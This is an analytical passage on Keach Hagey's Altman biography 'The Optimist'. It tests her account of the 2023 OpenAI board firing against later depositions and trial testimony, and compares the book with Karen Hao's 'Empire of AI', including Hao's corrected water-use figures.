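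The best evidence for Thiel's theory is a remark by Toner. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. But she said this after the firing, in reply to a threat, and it doesn't show that she had set out to destroy the company. Sutskever, whose vote the others needed, disagreed with her. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

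### Sutskever's deposition

Sutskever gave a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, four months after Hagey's book came out. Long extracts appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had never spoken to Hagey, so his answers are a useful test of her sources.

OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two sentences from the Journal extract. The first said that he had been waiting until the board's dynamics would allow Altman's removal. He confirmed it and explained that he needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had been considering it for at least a year. The second said he had been astounded by the staff's reaction because he had expected them to cheer. He said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. The correction is small, but Hagey was describing Sutskever's thoughts from other people's accounts, which made him sound more confident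 than he says he was.

Sutskever's memo about Altman ran to 52 pages. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever told the lawyers that he had thought dismissal was the right response. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman, so higher page counts for "the memos" don't necessarily contradict the 52-page figure.

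The deposition is most damaging to the board where it shows how little Sutskever knew first-hand. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also his only source for the claims that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour and that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. She had heard the Y Combinator story from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check the claims with Lightcap or Brockman, and he didn't ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had believed Murati completely and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

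Sutskever did know some things firsthand. Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever regarded as lying. In an older episode described in the memo, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. This behavior fits a deliberate plan to deceive less well than it fits Hagey's picture of Altman as a man who avoids confrontation.

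Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors needed someone to interview the people named in the memo before they acted, but Sutskever didn't recall the directors discussing this. Altman might have found out about the interviews, but Kwon's answer alone would have settled whether the Turbo complaint was sound.

Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger in which they would take over OpenAI. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. Practical obstacles ended the talks quickly. Toner called this part of his testimony false in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She said she hadn't set up the call with Anthropic and that the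 other directors hadn't supported a merger.

Sutskever confirmed the meeting again at the trial. Toner said that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. Their accounts are closer than Toner's post suggested. Both say the directors considered handing OpenAI to its rival's leaders, but they disagree about how keen anyone was. The talks are weak evidence that the directors had meant to merge all along, because the staff revolt gave them reason to listen to any plausible offer.

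### The trial and the New Yorker investigation

Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, so her testimony in May 2026 mattered more than his. In a recorded deposition, she said under oath that Altman had told her something untrue about the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Kwon's account had differed from Altman's and that she sent the model to the safety board anyway. Her testimony confirms the allegation in Hagey's account firsthand, since Altman made the statement to her. It also undercuts the premise of a question that Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofits at the same trial, which was that Altman had released Turbo without any safety review.

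Murati told the court she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She had made related complaints long before the firing. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic was creating "chaos and churn" and asked him to bring concerns about her work to her directly. The document is good evidence that she didn't invent her grievances later to justify the firing. But in it she wrote mostly about shifting priorities and confused management, and came nowhere near accusing him of a pattern of lying.

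Toner and McCauley largely repeated the reasons Hagey had given. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. All four witnesses had helped bring about the firing and had reason to defend it. But Sutskever was also testifying against his financial interest, since his shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion.

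Altman rejected their description of him. He wouldn't concede that the board had fired him for lying, and The Mendocino Voice's report on his testimony (2026) says he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The Daily Journal reports that under questioning he also admitted to lying occasionally, and that Musk's lawyer asked whether he told people what they wanted to hear regardless of the truth. That question is close to Hagey's thesis. Miscommunication could explain the research job that Altman seemed to promise to two people, but it is a poor explanation for his statement about McCauley, because he attributed to her a view on a specific matter that she says she never expressed.

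A month before this testimony, the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that they interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously unpublished internal memos. Farrow also listed more than 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's, separate from Sutskever's 52 pages. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) says that the memos came from Amodei as well as Sutskever, and quotes the reporters' summary of them: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

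Amodei's papers are the most valuable addition. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, well before the disputes of 2023, so his complaints don't depend on Murati's screenshots. He now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, but the notes he wrote as an OpenAI employee predate that rivalry. Together with the testimony, the papers make it harder to explain the firing as the work of one aggrieved executive and a credulous chief scientist. They don't settle whether Altman meant to deceive people or was avoiding arguments with them.

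### Hagey's forecast about the nonprofit

For Hagey, the firing also showed that nonprofit control of a company funded by investors is "not stable". The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and the staff could make that power impossible to use. Altman made much the same point in a podcast remark that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial. California Insider quotes him as saying that the board's power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice, which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

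In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The next month Hagey predicted that keeping the nonprofit in control would deter investors, who had seen a handful of directors nearly destroy the company in a weekend. Her view had some support, since SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion investment announced that spring, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

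OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's valuation still rose, from $300 billion in the $40 billion round to $852 billion by May 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

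Hagey's forecast was therefore wrong about the money, at least as she stated it. She was closer to right about the old structure, since OpenAI removed the cap on profits but kept the nonprofit formally in charge. Investors may also have drawn the opposite lesson from the firing, that a board which dismissed Altman would probably have to take him back. The foundation's stake gives it a reason to avoid trying to fire him again. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer valued the stake at about $200 billion, and a crisis like that of 2023 could wipe out much of it.

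Altman is chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. After resisting the question for a while, Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

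## Reviews of the book and comparison with "Empire of AI" and other accounts

Most critics reviewed *The Optimist* in the spring of 2025, months before Sutskever's deposition and a year before the trial, and most of them liked it. Book Marks, a website that grades reviews by their tone, lists four raves (from the New York Times, the Guardian, Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly) and a milder "positive" from the New Yorker. Several critics compared it with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, which Penguin Press published on the same day. Hagey and Hao agree about most of what happened inside OpenAI but interpret it differently.

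### What the reviewers argued

Tim Wu reviewed both books together in the New York Times. Norton and Penguin Random House both quote his phrase "excellent and deeply reported", Norton to advertise Hagey's book and Penguin Random House to advertise Hao's, but Wu called Hao's the broader and more critical of the two. In the New Yorker, Benjamin Wallace-Wells similarly found Hagey's biography "more conventional than Hao's" but compelling.

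James Ball, in the Guardian, liked the book for showing that people with ordinary motives are building AI. He called Altman "the great enigma at its core", a man who seems to mean well but whom others regularly accuse of manipulation. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and admired its anecdotes. In the one it thought most profound, Musk told an AI developer that his plan to settle Mars mattered more than superintelligent AI. Musk "got very quiet" when the developer replied that a rogue AI might follow people there.

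Shakeel Hashim reviewed both books in Transformer's *Book Review*, and how little Altman had changed over the decades struck him. His best example is Loopt, whose location tracking alarmed people who cared about privacy. Altman talked widely about those fears and used them to present Loopt as the careful company. He also went to Washington to suggest that lawmakers regulate the industry early, with Loopt helping to decide the rules. Hashim sees the same tactic in OpenAI's lobbying. Loopt's pitch is stronger evidence of continuity than Altman's childhood thoughts about computers, because Loopt made it in public years before OpenAI existed, while Hagey heard about the childhood thoughts from Altman himself.

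The most common complaint is that Hagey is too gentle with Altman. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* describes her book as "what could be called the authorised version", though "no hagiography". The reviewer thinks Hagey "explains away" some of Altman's behaviour as a dislike of conflict and a Silicon Valley habit of moving fast, and that she seems to believe the pursuit of superintelligent AI justifies the means. "Authorised" is misleading, since Altman objected to the book and had no say over the text. The charge about ends and means is also too strong. Hagey can explain why Altman misled people without approving of it, and she printed most of the evidence against him that worried the reviewer.

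Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was much less impressed. In *On Sam Altman*, Haggstrom (2025) called the book boring and said that Altman remains "an opaque and distant character throughout". He disliked the dozen or so short biographies of minor figures, which start with a birthplace and the parents' jobs and add nothing to the story. He also found little that was new to people who followed AI closely.

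Häggström's most substantial objection is that the book doesn't explain why Altman stopped talking about the risk of human extinction. Altman spoke openly about it until November 2023, at one point warning of "lights out for all of us", and then went quiet. Häggström wanted to know whether Altman had seen evidence that reassured him or had decided that such talk was bad for business. This is a real gap, because Hagey justifies the biography by the risks of AI. It is harder to blame her for Altman's opacity. Häggström wasn't sure whether it was a fault of the book or a trait of the man, and Ball, who admired the book, also came away thinking of Altman as an enigma.

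Ian Haworth, in the Washington Free Beacon, praised the research but thought Hagey had stretched a good newspaper profile into a book. He complained of padding and of stock scenes from technology founders' lives, such as the first computer and the exit from Stanford. He also agreed with Altman that a biography was premature. Later events partly support that view, since the founders' private notes and the sworn testimony became public after Hagey had finished. But she interviewed people about the firing within about a year of it, and some of them would have been less willing to talk once lawyers had questioned them.

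### Access and sources

Hao had far less help from OpenAI. She spent time at its offices in 2019 for MIT Technology Review and wrote the first major profile of the company, which described a gap between its idealistic image and its increasingly commercial conduct. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. While she was working on the book, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation (Deck, 2025, *The True Threat of OpenAI*). Altman criticised her book on social media.

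Employees talked to Hao anyway. Australian Book Review reports that she did more than 150 interviews with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees. Including outsiders, she did about 300 interviews. That total is close to Hagey's, but many of Hagey's interviewees knew Altman only from before OpenAI. Hao also had company memos and messages from Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system. Her sources described two staff retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence.

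Altman answered Hagey's questions, but Hao could not get answers from him. Hagey also covers his life before OpenAI much more fully. The Economist thinks being kept at a distance gave Hao's account "more bite". Hao had no reason to feel indebted to Altman for his time, but she also had fewer chances to hear his side, and her portrait relies more on people he had disappointed.

### Two episodes in both books

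Hashim writes that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. Both books say the firing began when Murati and Sutskever took complaints about Altman to the outside directors. In Hagey's account, Murati told Toner that if Altman couldn't talk you into something, he would "undermine you or destroy your credibility". Hao reports that several senior executives described his behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he seemed to lie to the directors even while they were confronting him about lying.

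The agreement between Hagey's and Hao's accounts is good evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as they believed. Wu pointed out that the two reporters relied mostly on the same sources, and Sutskever had himself relied heavily on Murati. Reporters who interview the same people will tend to hear the same story, including its mistakes.

Hagey attributes the firing mostly to Altman's dislike of confrontation, while Hao sees a more purposeful effort to prevent the directors from ever being able to check him. Hao also places the firing within a longer quarrel between "doomers", who fear AI, and "boomers", who want to build it quickly. She considers the two camps fundamentally alike, because both want to push towards superintelligence and believe it will transform the world. If Hagey is right, a more candid chief executive might have kept the board's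 trust. Hao thinks the heads of rival companies are caught up in the same struggle for power, so replacing Altman would have changed much less.

Hagey and Hao also differ on the agreements that OpenAI made departing employees sign. In May 2024 Vox reported that people who left had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Hashim thinks Hagey is "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", particularly here, whereas Hao treats the affair as another example of Altman lying. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, though executives do sign long documents they haven't read. Hao's conclusion is more likely if the reader already accepts the pattern Altman's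 colleagues described, but the documents alone don't prove it.

### Hao's empire

Hao says *Empire of AI* is "not a corporate book". Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI* quotes her calling it "a meditation on power". She argues that OpenAI behaves like a colonial empire by taking labour and natural resources from poorer countries, concentrating the wealth in a few American companies, and justifying this with the promise that AGI will benefit everyone.

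Hao traces the demand for resources to OpenAI's belief in scale. The company's researchers found that a model's performance improves predictably as they increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI therefore kept building larger models, which needed more chips, more text and more people to clean up the results. Hao went to see the people doing this work. Hagey covers the belief in scale mainly as the reason Altman had to raise so much money.

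In Nairobi, Hao met Mophat Okinyi, who worked for Sama, a contractor that OpenAI hired in 2021 to help build its content filters. He read about 15,000 passages a month, many depicting sexual violence and child abuse, and labelled them to train the filters. Sama paid him less than $13 a day. He became depressed, and his wife left him. Hao also profiles a refugee in Colombia who labels data for tiny payments, and campaigners in Chile and Uruguay who oppose new data centres. A conventional biography of Altman would not include these people, because he never met them.

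Even critics who admired this reporting disliked the theory built on it. The Economist says Hao "goes too far" in comparing AI companies to colonial empires. Hashim objects more strongly, especially to her comparison of AI with the cotton gin, which strengthened slavery in the American South. He also rejects her claim that technological revolutions tend to make life worse for people without power, citing enormous improvements in life expectancy and child mortality across all parts of society. This long-run evidence doesn't address her complaint about what Okinyi was paid in 2021, but it does count against the claim that new technology usually harms the powerless.

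Hashim is also right to reject Hao's argument that AGI is an absurd idea because nobody can define intelligence. OpenAI's definition avoids that difficulty, since it requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also faults Hao for dismissing catastrophic risks as speculation and for saying almost nothing about the harms of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Ftrain's *AI’s Hot, Hot Mess* adds that Hao leaves out the users. Hundreds of millions of people had chosen to use OpenAI's products, and any full account of the harms has to consider what those people were getting from them.

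### The water figures

Hao's chapter on the environment contained a serious mistake. In 2019 Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, and told the Chilean government that it might draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the area's roughly 88,000 residents consumed. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that this would mean each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, much less than a person needs to drink to survive.

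Hao (2025) confirmed the error and explained it. Google's figure comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. She had divided that by 5,097,946, which a government document listed as the residents' annual consumption in litres, and got 1,045. But the document's figure was actually in cubic metres, or units of 1,000 litres, so the correct ratio is 1.045. She corrected the sentence to say that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

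Masley thinks this still overstates what the data centre would have used, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could take. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw a similar amount and used about a fifth of it. On that basis, he estimates that the Chilean project would have added about 3% to demand on the local water system, which serves some 650,000 people. Hao replies that there is no agreed discount to apply to a permitted maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase. Her new wording is accurate about what Google could have taken. Masley's estimate is a better guide to what Google would probably have taken, though it rests on a comparison with a single site.

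She also corrected her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The University of California, Riverside, study she cited gives that range for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, including what power stations later return. Its estimate for consumption, the water that evaporates, is about a tenth as large. Masley commended her for both changes.

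WIRED (2025) pointed out that a facility requesting more water than a city's residents use is still a serious matter, especially in a country that has had about 15 years of drought. Google dropped the plan after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer. That outcome weakens the comparison with empire, since few colonial subjects could have stopped a foreign company in court. The project was also Google's and predates ChatGPT by three years, so it is better evidence about the data centre industry than about OpenAI. The mistake doesn't affect Hao's chapters on OpenAI's leadership, which rely on different sources.

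Hagey's book has had no comparable public correction. The closest came when Sutskever, under oath, slightly amended her account of how he expected the staff to react.

### Prizes, and other books on the subject

The prizes went to Hao's *Empire of AI*, which won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction in March 2026, three months after the corrections, and later the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for journalism. It was also longlisted for the Financial Times and Schroders business book prize, according to the Texas State Library's *2025 Business Book of the Year Longlist Revealed* (2025). *The Optimist* did better on lists of the year's best books. Practical Ecommerce's *Notable Business Books in 2025* (2025) lists it among the choices of The Economist and McKinsey, and Marginal Revolution's *Best non-fiction books of 2025* (2025) also includes it.

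*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World*, by the Bloomberg journalist Parmy Olson, had won the Financial Times prize the year before. Olson tells the story as a contest between Altman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In a reader's review, also titled *Supremacy*, Vincent notes that both men speak "in messianic terms" about AI and about the danger of the wrong people controlling it. Olson is the best of the three authors on DeepMind, which matters in Hagey's book mainly as the company that alarmed Musk and Altman. Her comparison of the two founders also gives readers a way to test Hagey's emphasis on character. Both men started with similar ideals and ended up depending on a technology giant, even though their temperaments are very different, so the cost of computing probably explains more of OpenAI's turn to business than Altman's salesmanship does. But Olson published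 in 2024, before Hagey reported the extent of Murati's part in the firing.

Two other books from 2025 cover matters that a biography of Altman can only touch on. *The Scaling Era*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, is an oral history in which people in AI describe the years from 2019 to 2025. Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, which won the 2025 Financial Times prize, is about Jensen Huang and the company he runs, Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI needed large sums to buy.
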